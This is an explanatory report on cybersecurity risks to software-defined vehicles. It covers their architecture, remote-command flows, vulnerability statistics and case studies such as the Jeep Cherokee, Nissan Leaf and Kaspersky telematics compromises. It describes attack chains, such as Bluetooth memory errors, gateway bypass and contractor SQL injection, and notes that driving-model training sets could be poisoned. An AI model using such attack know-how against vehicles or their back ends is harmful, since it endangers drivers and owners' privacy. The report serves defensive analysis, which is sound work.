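# Security risks to software-defined vehicles: remote compromise, data poisoning and authorization bypass

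## How a software-defined vehicle is built and connected

A software-defined vehicle is a car, van, bus or truck whose main functions are determined by software that the manufacturer can change after the sale. It keeps a near-permanent connection to the manufacturer's servers and usually to its owner's phone. Manufacturers use the connection to correct faults without a workshop visit and to sell functions after purchase. Attackers can use it to take over the vehicle's computers remotely or to send the vehicle unauthorized commands. They can also corrupt the data that the vehicle senses or learns from, without taking over its computers.

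The term "software-defined vehicle" spread in the early 2020s and still has no agreed definition (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026, *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle*). *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (De Vincenzi, Pesé and colleagues, 2024) adopts one that requires every software component to accept over-the-air updates, meaning new software sent wirelessly. Ten of the eleven industry experts who answered the paper's questionnaire rated the separation of software from hardware at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of relevance. An autonomous vehicle can drive itself, at least in part, and a connected vehicle exchanges data with servers, roadside equipment or other vehicles. A software-defined vehicle nearly always has a connection, because the manufacturer switches functions on and off remotely, but it need not drive itself.

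### From many control units to a few central computers

For decades, carmakers added functions by adding computers. Each of these electronic control units (ECUs) ran one function, such as the brakes or the fuel injection. The most advanced cars came to hold more than 100 ECUs, according to Liotou and colleagues. To change a function, a carmaker often had to go back to the ECU's supplier and alter both the software and the hardware, according to newmobility.news' *BMW’s new i3 cuts 600 meters of wiring with four central brains* (2026). The wiring grew as well. When Ford's engineers compared their electric Mustang Mach-E with a Tesla, they found that the Ford's wiring was about 1.6 kilometres longer and 32 kilograms heavier.

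Control units in this older design exchange short messages over a shared pair of wires called the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus. Each message goes to every other unit on the bus and carries a number that identifies its content, such as wheel speed or a request to lock the doors. Each unit acts on the messages whose numbers its software is programmed to use. The basic protocol has no field that proves which unit sent a message, so units need added message authentication to tell genuine messages from forged ones.

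Carmakers first simplified this arrangement by grouping control units by function, with one "domain controller" for the powertrain, for example, and another for driver assistance. The more recent zonal design groups parts by location. A zone controller in the front of the car powers the nearby sensors and motors and collects their signals, whether those parts belong to the lights or the brakes. Ethernet cables link the zone controllers to one or more powerful central computers at gigabits per second, much faster than CAN.

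BMW's current generation of cars is a production example. BMW Group's *Four Superbrains for the Neue Klasse* describes four central computers, which between them run infotainment, automated driving, driving dynamics, and basic functions such as vehicle access and climate control. The wiring is divided into four zones (front, centre, rear and roof), and is 600 metres shorter and 30% lighter than in the previous generation. The car contains more than 500 million lines of code. InsideEVs reported that Rivian, an American maker of electric trucks, went from 17 control units to seven. The change is incomplete, and the newest vehicles still use older kinds of control unit beneath the central computers. BMW keeps dedicated controllers for the battery, the charging equipment and many sensors and motors, and has not disclosed how many control units the four computers replace. Xiaomi's latest cars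 remain closer to the domain design.

The software on those central computers consists largely of services. A service is a program that offers data or an action to other programs through a fixed interface. For example, one service might publish the wheel speed, and the driver-assistance software subscribes to it regardless of which computer produced the figure. Middleware, a layer of software between the operating system and the applications, helps services find one another and carries their messages. Engineers can then add or replace one service without rebuilding the rest. De Vincenzi and colleagues point out that this design weakens isolation, because programs of very different importance to safety share processors and communication channels, whereas the older design kept them in separate boxes.

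### Networks, radios and sensors

Vehicles have several internal networks, and a gateway computer controls which messages can pass between them. *0 Days And Mitigations Roadways To Exploit And Secure Connected BMW Cars* (2019) describes an earlier generation of BMWs in which the infotainment system had its own CAN bus and an Ethernet switch blocked the direct Ethernet path from one of the system's processors to the central gateway. In newer cars of that period, BMW merged the gateway and the switch into the computer that manages body functions.

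The infotainment system runs the touchscreen, navigation, audio and voice assistant, often on the Android or QNX operating system. The telematics unit is the computer with the mobile modem. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes its three links: 4G or 5G to the manufacturer's cloud, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to nearby phones, and CAN to the control units. The unit is therefore connected to both the public mobile network and the wires that carry control messages.

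The mobile link connects the car to the back end, the servers on which the manufacturer and its suppliers store vehicle data and from which they send commands and updates. An owner's phone app normally communicates with the car through the back end rather than directly. Of the 48 vehicles that Wang and colleagues used in hacking competitions in China between January 2023 and April 2024, 34 had a remote-control app.

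A vehicle with driver assistance also takes in data through its sensors, and Liotou and colleagues compare their strengths. Cameras capture fine detail but work less well in poor light and bad weather. Radar measures distance and speed reliably through rain, but at a coarser resolution. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, maps the surroundings precisely but costs more. Ultrasonic sensors cover the last few metres when parking. The vehicle relies on satellite navigation to find its position, but this is less accurate in tunnels and dense cities, so the software combines it with data from motion sensors. Combining several kinds of sensor gives better results than using any one alone.

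Over-the-air updates connect these parts. Before release, the manufacturer compiles the new software, checks that it fits the hardware and the other modules, and tests it in a simulator or similar closed environment. The back end then sends the software with data that lets the vehicle check its origin and integrity. The vehicle installs the update and returns to the old version if the installation fails. An update to the brake or steering software needs much more testing than a new navigation screen.

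### Basic terms of security and safety

An attacker is a person or group that deliberately tries to make a system do or reveal something its rules forbid. A vulnerability is a flaw in design, code or settings that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw.

Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorization checks whether that party may perform the requested action on that particular vehicle. Someone who sold a car last month can still log in to their own account in the app, but that login should not let them unlock the car. Integrity means that no one has altered data or software without permission.

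A functional safety hazard is a possible source of injury from malfunctioning vehicle electronics, with no attacker involved. For example, a control unit might fail to apply the brakes because a component has worn out.

### A remote unlock, from phone to door

Android's *Set up remote access* describes a hypothetical sample design for sending tasks to a parked car, using an overnight software update as its example. It also lists the checks that each part must make. An unlock command takes much the same route, and the sequence below adds the last hop to the door.

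1. The owner taps the unlock button, and the app sends a request to the back end. The check here is authentication of the person. For Ram trucks, Mopar's *Connected Services Remote Door Lock/Unlock FAQs* mention a username, a password and a separate security PIN.

2. A server in the back end looks up the vehicle and must check authorization: may this user unlock this vehicle today? The answer rests on a stored link between user and vehicle. Before creating that link, the server should obtain electronic proof that the request comes from the vehicle it names, or verify in some other way that the user currently owns it.

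3. A second server, which holds an open connection to the telematics unit, passes the command on. It must accept commands only from servers on an approved list, authenticate the telematics unit, and deliver the message to the target vehicle alone.

4. The telematics unit receives the command and must authenticate the server that sent it. If the computer that has to act is asleep, the telematics unit has it woken.

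5. The telematics unit sends a message over the internal network to the control unit for the doors, which works the locks. The car-audio explainer *Don't Suffer with Slow Smartphone Vehicle Control Solutions* describes this hop and the confirmation that returns to the phone by the same path. The gateway should pass only the kinds of message that the telematics unit has reason to send, and the vehicle should check its own state. Mopar requires it to be in park or at a standstill.

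A command can take three minutes or more to reach the vehicle, according to Mopar. If the vehicle doesn't also check the command, it carries out whatever the manufacturer's server sends, and one mistake in the server's authorization check is enough to let an unauthorized person open the door.

Tesla adds a check inside the car for commands from other companies' apps. Tesla tells developers that its servers forward a command only if the app holds a valid access token from the user. The car then checks that the command is digitally signed with a key on the car's own list. Under Tesla's *Developer's Guide to Virtual Keys*, a trusted user must add that key, and Tesla intends this requirement to hold even against its own back end. The protection has gaps, because cars from Tesla's business programme can receive keys automatically and, according to Tesla's *Vehicle Commands*, most business vehicles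 and Model S and Model X cars from before 2021 don't require signed commands.

Changes of ownership complicate all of these designs. In Android's sample design, a factory reset erases the identifier stored in the car but does not notify the servers. The previous owner can still wake the car remotely, although the car will no longer run the task. To end that access completely, someone has to unlink the old account separately.

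### From a car's cameras to a new driving model

Cars also send driving data back to the carmaker. Driver assistance depends on models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from a collection of examples, called the training set, instead of following hand-written rules. Carmakers used to gather these examples mainly with their own test vehicles. Mercedes-Benz now considers that source too narrow and is adding recordings from customers who consent. Volkswagen Group's *Learning from Data* announced a similar scheme, planned to start in Germany in the last quarter of 2024.

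BMW's version, which covers the new iX3 and i3, shows the first half of the loop in detail. According to BMW Group's *Start der Erhebung von Bilddaten aus BMW Kundenfahrzeugen* (2026), a German press release, collection could begin in Germany on 1 April 2026, again only with the customer's consent. Hard braking, a sudden swerve or an intervention by the emergency brake assistant triggers a recording of data from the outside cameras and other sensors, along with figures such as speed and steering angle. Software in the car blurs faces and number plates as far as it can before the data leaves for the back end. There an automatic process deletes the vehicle identification number, which protects the customer's privacy but also prevents BMW from tracing a faulty recording to the car that sent it.

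Developers then choose which recordings deserve a place in the training set. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, reduce the common selection methods to a score for each driving scene s:

V(s) = w₁R(s) + w₂U(s) + w₃D(s)

R is the physical risk in the scene, U is the current model's uncertainty about it, and D is its distance from what the training set already contains. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts. A near miss with a cyclist on an icy bridge would score high on all three terms, while an ordinary kilometre of motorway would score high on none. A scene's score changes over time because U falls once the model has learned to handle it. Xu and colleagues recommend logging which data went into each version of the model, so that engineers can trace a loss of performance to the recordings they added or removed.

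Each recording also needs labels that mark the pedestrians, lanes and traffic signs in it. Human annotators are accurate but expensive. An existing model can handle the volume but makes labelling errors, so Xu and colleagues would reserve people for the rare and dangerous scenes. Engineers then train a new version of the model on the labelled recordings and test it. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes Tesla's method, which includes a trial in "shadow mode", where the new model runs silently in customers' cars on live sensor data without controlling the vehicle.

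*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) calls the whole cycle a data flywheel. The system flags cases that the model got wrong, annotators relabel them, engineers retrain the model, and the manufacturer sends it to customers' cars as an over-the-air update. Those cars then record data for the next model. According to the paper, Tesla had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving data by early 2026.

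## Where an attacker can enter, and where flaws are found

The attack surface of a software-defined vehicle is the set of all points at which an attacker can send data or commands to the vehicle or to a system it depends on. It includes servers in the manufacturer's data centre, a socket under the dashboard, and even a camera, since an attacker can hold something up in front of it. An entry point need not have a flaw, so a Bluetooth radio counts even if its software has no known vulnerability. A vulnerability in a brake controller helps an outside attacker only if some entry point leads to it.

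Researchers usually sort entry points by how close the attacker has to get. In a literature review summarized by Wang and colleagues, Pekaric and colleagues grouped 48 types of attack into physical, close-range and remote. Software-defined vehicles need a fourth group, because an attacker can also corrupt something the car relies on, such as a server or a software library, without sending the car a signal. How far the attacker can then get depends on how well the car's parts are separated. In *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles*, Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues (2025) criticize the survey by De Vincenzi and colleagues for leaving out this later stage, in which an attacker who has taken over the infotainment system goes on to reach functions such as collision avoidance.

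### Entry points by the access they demand

Physical access lets an attacker reach deepest into a single car, but the attacker has to visit each one. The diagnostic port, which mechanics use to read fault codes, leads to the internal networks. Wang and colleagues point out that these networks usually trust any device that someone plugs in, so an attacker can use the port to send forged control messages. An attacker can also use the car's wiring directly. Sghaier and colleagues cite a Toyota RAV4 that thieves stole in 2022 by attacking its CAN bus. USB sockets lead to the infotainment system, as do debugging connections that some manufacturers keep open for maintenance.

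An attacker can exploit a car's short-range radio from the next parking space. In a relay attack on a keyless car, two devices pass signals between the car and a key that is out of range, so the car responds as if the key were beside it. In a replay attack, the attacker records a valid signal and transmits it later. Either attack can open the doors. Wang and colleagues confirmed only 15 flaws in keys and similar radio components, but these included three of the nine flaws they rated critical.

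Bluetooth and Wi-Fi connect to the infotainment system, which often has many open network ports it doesn't need for normal operation. From there an attacker may be able to read the owner's data, or reach the driving functions if the car does not separate them from the infotainment system. Cameras, radar and satellite-navigation receivers accept signals from anyone nearby, so an attacker can mislead the driving software with false signals without taking over any computer.

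An attacker using the mobile network can be in another country. The usual entry point is the telematics unit, which has high privileges inside the car. An attacker who controls it may only need to get past the gateway to reach the control units. In a zonal design, the telematics unit also provides a path to the central computer. The infotainment system can be a remote entry point too. In 2015, researchers used it to interfere with a Jeep Cherokee's driving functions.

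Indirect attacks go through something the car already trusts. The back end is the most powerful example, since it can send genuine commands and updates to every car of a brand. It is also large, with an average of 5.1 cloud platforms per car according to Wang and colleagues. A 2026 attack on two brands targeted the back end's login servers, which control who is accepted as a legitimate user.

The phone app can carry out any action the owner is allowed to perform remotely. Wang and colleagues found apps that linked a command to the car only by its vehicle identification number, with no further encryption, so an attacker could replay the command. A public charger handles drivers' identity and billing data and negotiates the charging process with the car. All ten charger flaws in Wang and colleagues' dataset exposed private data, and none gave control of a vehicle.

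Suppliers are another indirect route, because their code arrives in the car as part of the manufacturer's own software. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology ran five scanning tools over 20 open-source projects that carmakers use in vehicles or in development, and found 827 vulnerable libraries (ready-made pieces of code), according to *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026). *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a scan that found known vulnerabilities in 84 of the 1,532 components of Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Another tool in the same paper flagged 91 of Apollo's dependencies for review and none in the core of Autoware, a comparable project, so exposure varies a good deal between codebases. But a vulnerable library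 in a repository doesn't prove that any car on the road runs an exploitable version of it.

The training set is the entry point farthest from the car. An attacker who can add altered recordings or labels to it may change how the next driving model behaves, and the manufacturer then delivers that model to customers' cars in an ordinary update.

Attacks that don't require being near a particular car can generally affect more cars. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, the flaws rated critical were mainly those that affected every car of a brand or model, or more than 300,000 vehicles. Four of the nine critical flaws were in cloud platforms. A flaw in a key can also be rated critical, because all cars of a model may share the same key design, but a thief still has to go to each car.

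### Three counts of flaws

The most recent count comes from Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues in the Gothenburg and Chalmers group that scanned the libraries. It was published in *Software Quality Journal* on 12 September 2026. They collected 413 automotive entries, covering January 2022 to September 2024, from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of reported software flaws, and sorted them by affected software, severity and the stage of development at which each flaw arose. Öz reports that external applications made up 36.2% of the total, chips and embedded software 23.5%, and telematics 14.8%. Flaws arose most often during coding, followed by design. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* that about 45% had a high severity rating.

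The researchers compared these entries with earlier research on 2010 to 2019. Basu said the share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services had "nearly tripled", in a statement carried by gHale (2026) in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*. The earlier research is probably M. Gülsever's thesis *A Study on Vulnerabilities in Connected Cars*, which covers the same years and drew partly on the repository of a security company, Upstream. If so, the baseline is shaky, because Basu and Staron (2025) wrote in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* that the thesis did not make clear how it counted points of attack. But the group also applied the earlier study's method to the new entries and still found a larger share for external software, so a change in sorting rules is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

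Basu and Staron's own paper covers a longer period with a single method. They searched the same US database for entries from 2018 to September 2024, starting with 172 automotive keywords and dropping those that returned nothing. They then read the results and removed false matches, such as an entry that described a web attack as a "vehicle" for running malicious code. This left 1,663 flaws, which they sorted by hand into eight areas of automotive software. The table shows the two areas that changed most and combines the other six.

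| Year | Chips and embedded software | External applications | All other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 134 | 9 | 32 |
| 2019 | 334 | 3 | 26 |
| 2020 | 226 | 11 | 58 |
| 2021 | 209 | 41 | 47 |
| 2022 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| 2023 | 22 | 53 | 99 |
| 2024 (to September) | 1 | 38 | 78 |

By these figures, external applications rose from 6% of all entries in 2018–2021 to 32% in 2022–2024. Much of that jump comes from the first column. Without chips, the share rises from 28% to 41%, a far smaller increase. Reports about external applications rose from about 16 a year to about 61 a year, with a peak in 2022.

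The fall in chip entries from 334 to one is weak evidence that chips improved. Basu and Staron trace the 2019 peak to a large batch of reports about chips from a single supplier, Qualcomm. An earlier thesis, *A Study of Vulnerabilities and Weaknesses in Connected Cars*, found 183 reports from Qualcomm and 28 from the rest of the industry, and analysed Qualcomm separately to avoid skewed results. A keyword search also finds a chip flaw only if the entry mentions cars, so a supplier's flaws can drop out of the count if it rewords its entries.

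Basu and Staron's "external applications" category is also broad. It covers software for charging, parking, fleet management, car rental, dealerships and insurance. Reports of SQL injection, in which text that an attacker enters into a website runs as a database command, rose from four in 2021 to 40 in 2022. Such a flaw in a rental company's booking site can expose customers' records without giving the attacker access to a car.

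Wang and colleagues based their study on working attacks instead of catalogue entries. They ran eight competitions, each lasting about 15 days and involving six vehicles, and also accepted reports from researchers at other times. Competitors got a car and its app but no technical documents. They then had to repeat each attack on a second car of the same model, to which they had no legitimate access. Of 890 reports, 649 remained after testing on real vehicles, expert review and removal of duplicates. Cloud platforms accounted for 245 of these (37.8%) and infotainment systems for 208 (32.0%).

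Authorization flaws formed the largest class, with 236 cases or 36.4%. The class includes 75 weak passwords and eight cases of identity spoofing, which are strictly failures of authentication. Without them, 153 cases remain, or 23.6% of the total, still more than the 112 information leaks in second place. Most of the 153 are plain unauthorized access, mainly in cloud platforms, infotainment systems and apps.

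Two groups with quite different methods both found many flaws outside the car. Wang and colleagues provide the better evidence about the services that control cars, because nearly all of the 321 flaws they found outside the vehicle were in cloud platforms and apps, and each one worked in a test. Both groups also say that many of the flaws are basic. gHale quotes Basu on passwords that nobody had changed since installation, and Wang and colleagues found that the cars they tested still had known flaws for which fixes had been available since 2017.

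### What the counts leave out

Most reported flaws never lead to a known attack. According to Öz, the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used includes only 17 automotive flaws from the period of the 2026 Gothenburg study. Basu told Öz that the research cannot establish what share of cars an attacker could hack. Even a working exploit may do little damage. Wang and colleagues rated 55% of the 649 flaws they assessed as low risk. They judged that 84% could expose private data and 1.5% could cause a driving accident.

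The counts also depend on where people look, and people tend to look where searching is easy. Wang and colleagues recorded the skills used to find each flaw. For 243 of the 245 cloud flaws, the skill was penetration testing, which here means probing a running service from outside. For 135 of the 208 infotainment flaws, someone first had to copy the software out of the hardware. Teams had 15 days and could win a share of more than $340,000 in bounties, so they had good reason to begin with the servers. They reported no sensor flaws, but this is little evidence that sensors are secure, because the study considered only software flaws. Sghaier and colleagues note that other researchers had already made a Tesla Model S perceive objects that did not exist.

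Sorting the flaws also requires judgement. Basu and Staron's yearly figures add up to 530 flaws, while their later study with three more colleagues has 413 for the same 33 months and from the same database. If a manufacturer repairs its own server without telling anyone, the flaw may never reach a public database.

Security companies, which have products to sell, also publish their own totals. VicOne's *Shifting Gears for 2025* estimates that cyberattacks cost the industry $1.0 billion in 2022 and $22.5 billion in 2024. About 93% of the increase comes from data leakage, which rose from $4.0 million in 2022 to $9.7 billion in 2023 and $20.0 billion in 2024. The more than two-thousandfold rise in the first year looks more like the result of a few huge leaks, or a new way to price them, than of more frequent attacks.

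SecurityBrief UK reported that another company, PCA, named in-vehicle Ethernet as the most common of 14 entry methods, with 25% of the vulnerabilities it tracked in one quarter. That ranking is hard to compare with the academic ones because a remote attacker reaches an internal network after entering somewhere else. The figure may therefore describe where the flaws are rather than how an attacker would get in.

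### The Volkswagen Group data exposure

One well-known case caused harm without anyone taking control of a vehicle. In December 2024 it emerged that data from about 800,000 Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Skoda electric cars had been open to anyone on the internet for several months. According to gHale, the data included precise satellite positions and the owners' email addresses, telephone numbers and home addresses. Anyone reading it could see where and when a person had driven a particular car, which is enough to learn where they work, which clinic they visit and when their house is empty.

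The weakness was in the cloud service that the cars uploaded their data to. An ethical hacking group found it after a whistleblower's tip. According to gHale, the leak was closed before attackers used it, though misuse is hard to rule out because copying data leaves the original in place.

An access check on the stored data would have stopped the exposure. Storing only approximate positions and keeping them separate from owners' names and addresses would have reduced the harm if that check failed. No protection inside the car would have helped, because the cars were sending their data to the right place.

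## Taking over a vehicle's computers from outside

In a remote compromise, an attacker takes control of a vehicle's computers without physical access, for example by running their own code on them. The Volkswagen exposure was not a remote compromise, because it did not affect the cars themselves.

An attacker can also misuse a legitimate remote command. In that case, the car's computers run the manufacturer's software as intended, and the fault is in a system that accepts a request from the wrong person. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers* reports that hackers could unlock the doors and start the engine of every connected car from two large carmakers because of hardcoded passwords and a login check they could bypass. Such an attacker can use only the commands the manufacturer built, whereas someone who has compromised the telematics unit can send any message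 that its hardware and the gateway allow, including messages that no phone app offers. A manufacturer can fix its own server once for all its customers, but a flaw in the car's software remains until each car installs an update.

### The chain of compromise

An attack that starts at a vehicle's radio and ends at its brakes typically takes five steps: reach an exposed service, run code on it, gain higher privileges, cross the gateway, and send messages that a control unit acts on. Blocking any of these steps protects the driving functions, but the attacker may already have achieved their goal, since control of the infotainment system alone can be enough to record conversations in the car.

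A service is exposed to attack if it accepts data from outsiders. The program that pairs a phone with the car, for example, has to do this. Manufacturers can switch off services that the car doesn't need, and mobile operators can block incoming connections. Both measures are cheap, but neither protects the services that customers use.

Attackers often exploit memory errors to run their own code. For example, a program may set aside space for a short reply from a phone, then copy in whatever arrives without checking its length. The excess overwrites neighbouring data that controls what the processor does next. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most errors of this kind, but switching to them means rewriting code that already works and has passed its safety tests, much of which belongs to suppliers. A memory-safe program can still contain a default password. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*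 (Childs, 2026) lists the first day's results from a hacking contest for vehicle equipment. At least eight of the 24 successful entries relied on memory errors, while others used hard-coded passwords, missing authentication or injected commands.

The attacker's code starts with only the rights of the program it took over, and isolation keeps it from gaining more. Each program runs under a restricted account or in its own virtual machine, so a flaw in the music player doesn't let an attacker rewrite system files. Isolation uses memory and processing time, and engineers have to design a safe way for the separated programs to exchange data. It fails if a program has more rights than it needs or if the software that separates the programs has a flaw. Software-defined vehicles depend on isolation more than older cars do because their programs share central computers.

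A strict gateway holds a list of the messages that each internal network may send to each of the others, and drops everything else. This makes the system less flexible. A carmaker that sells a new function after purchase may have to change the list, and workshop tools need access to almost every control unit, so carmakers can be tempted to allow whole ranges of messages. Even an exact list does not stop a harmful message of a permitted type.

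At the last step, a control unit acts on a forged message because basic CAN provides no way to check the sender. But some units apply their own conditions, such as refusing a workshop command unless the car is standing still.

Intrusion detection software can look for signs of an attack at several of these steps. On a CAN bus, it typically learns the normal timing and content of messages and flags departures from them. If the wheel-speed message arrives twice as often as usual, someone may be adding forged copies, which are much easier to detect than a single well-formed command.

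False alarms limit how the detection software can respond. If a car's data bus carries 1,000 messages a second and the detector wrongly flags one in a million, it would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes of driving. If the car blocks every suspicious message, it may drop a genuine braking request. If it only reports them, the manufacturer's security staff may learn of an attack too late to help the driver, though early enough to protect other cars.

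### From the laboratory to the Jeep recall

Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego began with the last step of a remote attack, controlling a car through its internal networks. In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), they connected a computer to a car's diagnostic port and sent messages on those networks. They could disable the brakes, brake individual wheels and stop the engine, whatever the driver did. They also crossed from one internal network to another by reprogramming a control unit connected to both.

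A year later, in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues (2011) ran their code on a car's computers through its CD player, Bluetooth connection and mobile link. This met an obvious objection to the group's earlier paper, that anyone who can get inside a car can also cut the brake lines. The two papers together covered the whole route from a distant attacker to the brakes, but the researchers did not name the car, and the public took little notice.

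In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek attacked a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist, who had agreed to the test, drove it on a motorway. A service in the infotainment system accepted commands without a password from devices on the same American mobile network. The infotainment processor could not send arbitrary CAN messages, but it could install new software on a neighbouring chip that could. That chip didn't check whether the software came from the manufacturer. On the motorway, Miller and Valasek stopped the engine from driving the wheels. They disabled the brakes only at low speed and turned the steering wheel only at low speed in reverse.

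Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, as Öz recounts. A password on the exposed service would have stopped the attack at its first step, and a signature check on the second chip would have kept it inside the infotainment system. The mobile operator blocked the attack's route across its network, but the cars still needed new software, which Fiat Chrysler posted to owners on USB sticks. A manufacturer can send such a repair much faster over the air, provided the update system itself is secure.

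### PerfektBlue and the limits of one Bluetooth flaw

The security company PCA Cyber Security gave the name PerfektBlue to four flaws in BlueSDK, a Bluetooth program that the supplier OpenSynergy sells to makers of infotainment systems. In the most serious flaw, the program uses an object in memory without checking that it still exists, which lets an attacker run code. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers identify critical vulnerabilities in automotive Bluetooth systems*, PCA demonstrated the attack on infotainment units from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda, with software from 2020 to 2023. A fourth manufacturer, which PCA did not name, also uses BlueSDK.

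In its demonstrations, PCA got as far as running commands on the infotainment unit. An attacker with that access might be able to track the car's location, record audio and read contacts. They would need further flaws to reach other vehicle systems, and their success would depend on how the car separates its networks.

The attacker also has to pair a device with the car. heise online's *PerfektBlue* reports that, according to Volkswagen, the attacker must be within about five to seven metres, the car must be in pairing mode, and the owner must accept the unfamiliar device. Volkswagen added that an attacker could not reach the steering, brakes, engine or driver assistance this way, because those functions run on a different control unit with its own protection.

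heise online doubts that last assurance, since known attacks have often started in the infotainment system and moved on through the car's internal wiring. The doubt is reasonable, but it rests on other cars. PCA did not demonstrate a route past the infotainment unit, and Volkswagen's statement doesn't include a test that would let outsiders confirm its claim. heise online nevertheless considers a successful attack quite unlikely because of the pairing requirement.

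PCA reported the flaws in May 2024, and OpenSynergy sent corrected software to its customers that September. Some manufacturers still didn't have it in June 2025, according to CyberScoop. The software had to pass from OpenSynergy through the supply chain to the carmaker, and then to the owner, who usually has to accept the update. A carmaker without a complete list of the components in its infotainment system may not know that it needs the update.

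### The Nissan Leaf, from Bluetooth to the steering wheel

The same company, then called PCAutomotive, completed the attack chain in a different car, a Nissan Leaf built in 2020. *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* (Evdokimov and Motspan, 2025) describes ten flaws in the car. The team studied its electronics on a test bench made of parts from eBay and a scrapyard in Budapest.

The team got in through the program that handles hands-free calls, which copied part of a phone's reply into memory without properly checking the length. The program ran with full administrative rights, so the attack code controlled the infotainment computer's operating system from the start. The first attack had to come from within Bluetooth range, but after that the team could control the system from any distance through the car's own internet connection.

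The Leaf did have defences at most points along the route. The table shows how the team dealt with each.

| Defence | How it fared |
|---|---|
| Pairing only when a particular menu is open | The car then completed the pairing without asking the driver. Jamming the radio could prompt a driver to open the menu. |
| Random placement of programs in memory, to make memory errors harder to exploit | Software libraries always loaded at the same addresses, which gave the attacker fixed points to aim at. |
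| Firewall on outgoing connections | The attacker's code had the rights to remove its rules. The car also didn't filter the requests that look up internet addresses, so the team could hide its traffic in them. |
| Integrity check on system files | A flaw in the chip's start-up checks, public since 2017, let the team disable it. |
| List of permitted CAN messages in the infotainment system | The team bypassed it through a memory error in the chip that handles CAN. |
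| Signature check on that chip's software | It prevented the team from installing altered software, but the memory error let them run code anyway. |
| Gateway between internal networks | It let through a block of 256 message numbers that included workshop commands. |
| Intrusion detection in the infotainment system | There was none. |

The researchers bought Nissan's workshop equipment and recorded its traffic to learn which commands the control units would accept. The messages they finally sent were therefore of the same kind as the workshop equipment's, but came from an unauthorized source. If the gateway had blocked workshop commands from the infotainment network, the team would have needed another way to reach the steering. The driver-assistance control unit could also have rejected the steering command while the car was moving.

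SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) reports that the researchers could track the car, take pictures of its screen and record conversations. They could also operate the doors, windows, mirrors, lights, wipers and horn, and turn the steering wheel even while the car was moving. They did not gain control of the accelerator or the brakes, according to Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025). CyberInsider's *Nissan Leaf Remotely Hacked via Bluetooth and DNS Attack* therefore overstates the attack when it describes "complete remote control over the vehicle", though control of the steering alone could cause a crash.

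PCAutomotive reported the flaws to Nissan in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed them the following January. The researchers contacted Bosch, the supplier of the infotainment system, in September 2024, and Bosch replied that it had received no information about the flaws from Nissan. Nissan declined to tell SecurityWeek which countermeasures it had taken.

### Kaspersky's route through a contractor

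The Jeep and Leaf attacks entered through the cars' own radios. Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) describes a security audit in which the testers started from the website of a carmaker's contractor and gained access to systems inside the vehicles. Kaspersky does not name the carmaker.

The contractor ran a wiki that anyone on the internet could open. Kaspersky's researchers used a previously unknown SQL injection flaw in it to get a list of users and their hashed passwords. Hashing scrambles a password with a one-way function, which protects long random passwords well, but an attacker can find common ones by hashing guesses and comparing the results. The researchers recovered some weak passwords this way and used them to log in to the contractor's bug tracker, where someone had stored configuration details for the manufacturer's telematics servers and another file of hashed passwords.

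A misconfigured firewall on the vehicle side of the network exposed internal servers. The researchers logged in to one with a password they had already obtained and found a second contractor's credentials, which gave them full control of the telematics infrastructure. They used its command for updating cars' telematics units to install modified software on one unit. From there they reached the CAN bus and then systems including the engine and transmission.

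The attackers compromised the vehicles remotely through a legitimate update command, which worked as designed but delivered their software. Control of the servers would not have been enough if the telematics unit had accepted only software signed by the manufacturer and the signing key had been stored elsewhere. Kaspersky also recommends two-factor authentication for contractors and a check inside the telematics unit that commands are genuine. A second login factor would have made the guessed passwords much less useful, though it would have added a step for staff.

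Kaspersky says that an attacker could have forced gear changes or switched off the engine while a car was moving, and could have reached all of the manufacturer's connected vehicles. It doesn't describe testing those effects on a moving car, and outsiders can't check the result without knowing the manufacturer. Kaspersky also sells security products. But each weakness it describes is common, and the route from server to car is more worrying than the Leaf's because the attacker would not need to be near any vehicle.

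### Pwn2Own and other cases from 2026

The Pwn2Own Automotive contest pays researchers to demonstrate previously unknown flaws in vehicle equipment, and its organiser passes the flaws to the manufacturers. In January 2026 it paid $1,047,000 for 76 such flaws over three days, according to Childs. The previous year's total was $886,000, according to SecurityWeek.

The headline figures are weak evidence about hijacking cars. Childs lists 29 first-day attempts, of which 14 were against chargers and 14 against infotainment units from Alpine, Kenwood and Sony that owners buy separately. The only attempt on a carmaker's own equipment was against Tesla's infotainment system. The French company Synacktiv won $35,000 for combining a flaw that leaked information with a memory error, but it attacked through a USB connection, so this was not a remote compromise. The published results include no case of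 anyone going on from Tesla's infotainment system to the driving functions.

In some of the charger attacks, teams that took over Autel and Phoenix Contact chargers also manipulated the signal on the charging connector, which the charger uses to communicate with the car. An attacker could in principle use that connection to exploit a flaw in the car's charging software, but no such attack appears in the contest results.

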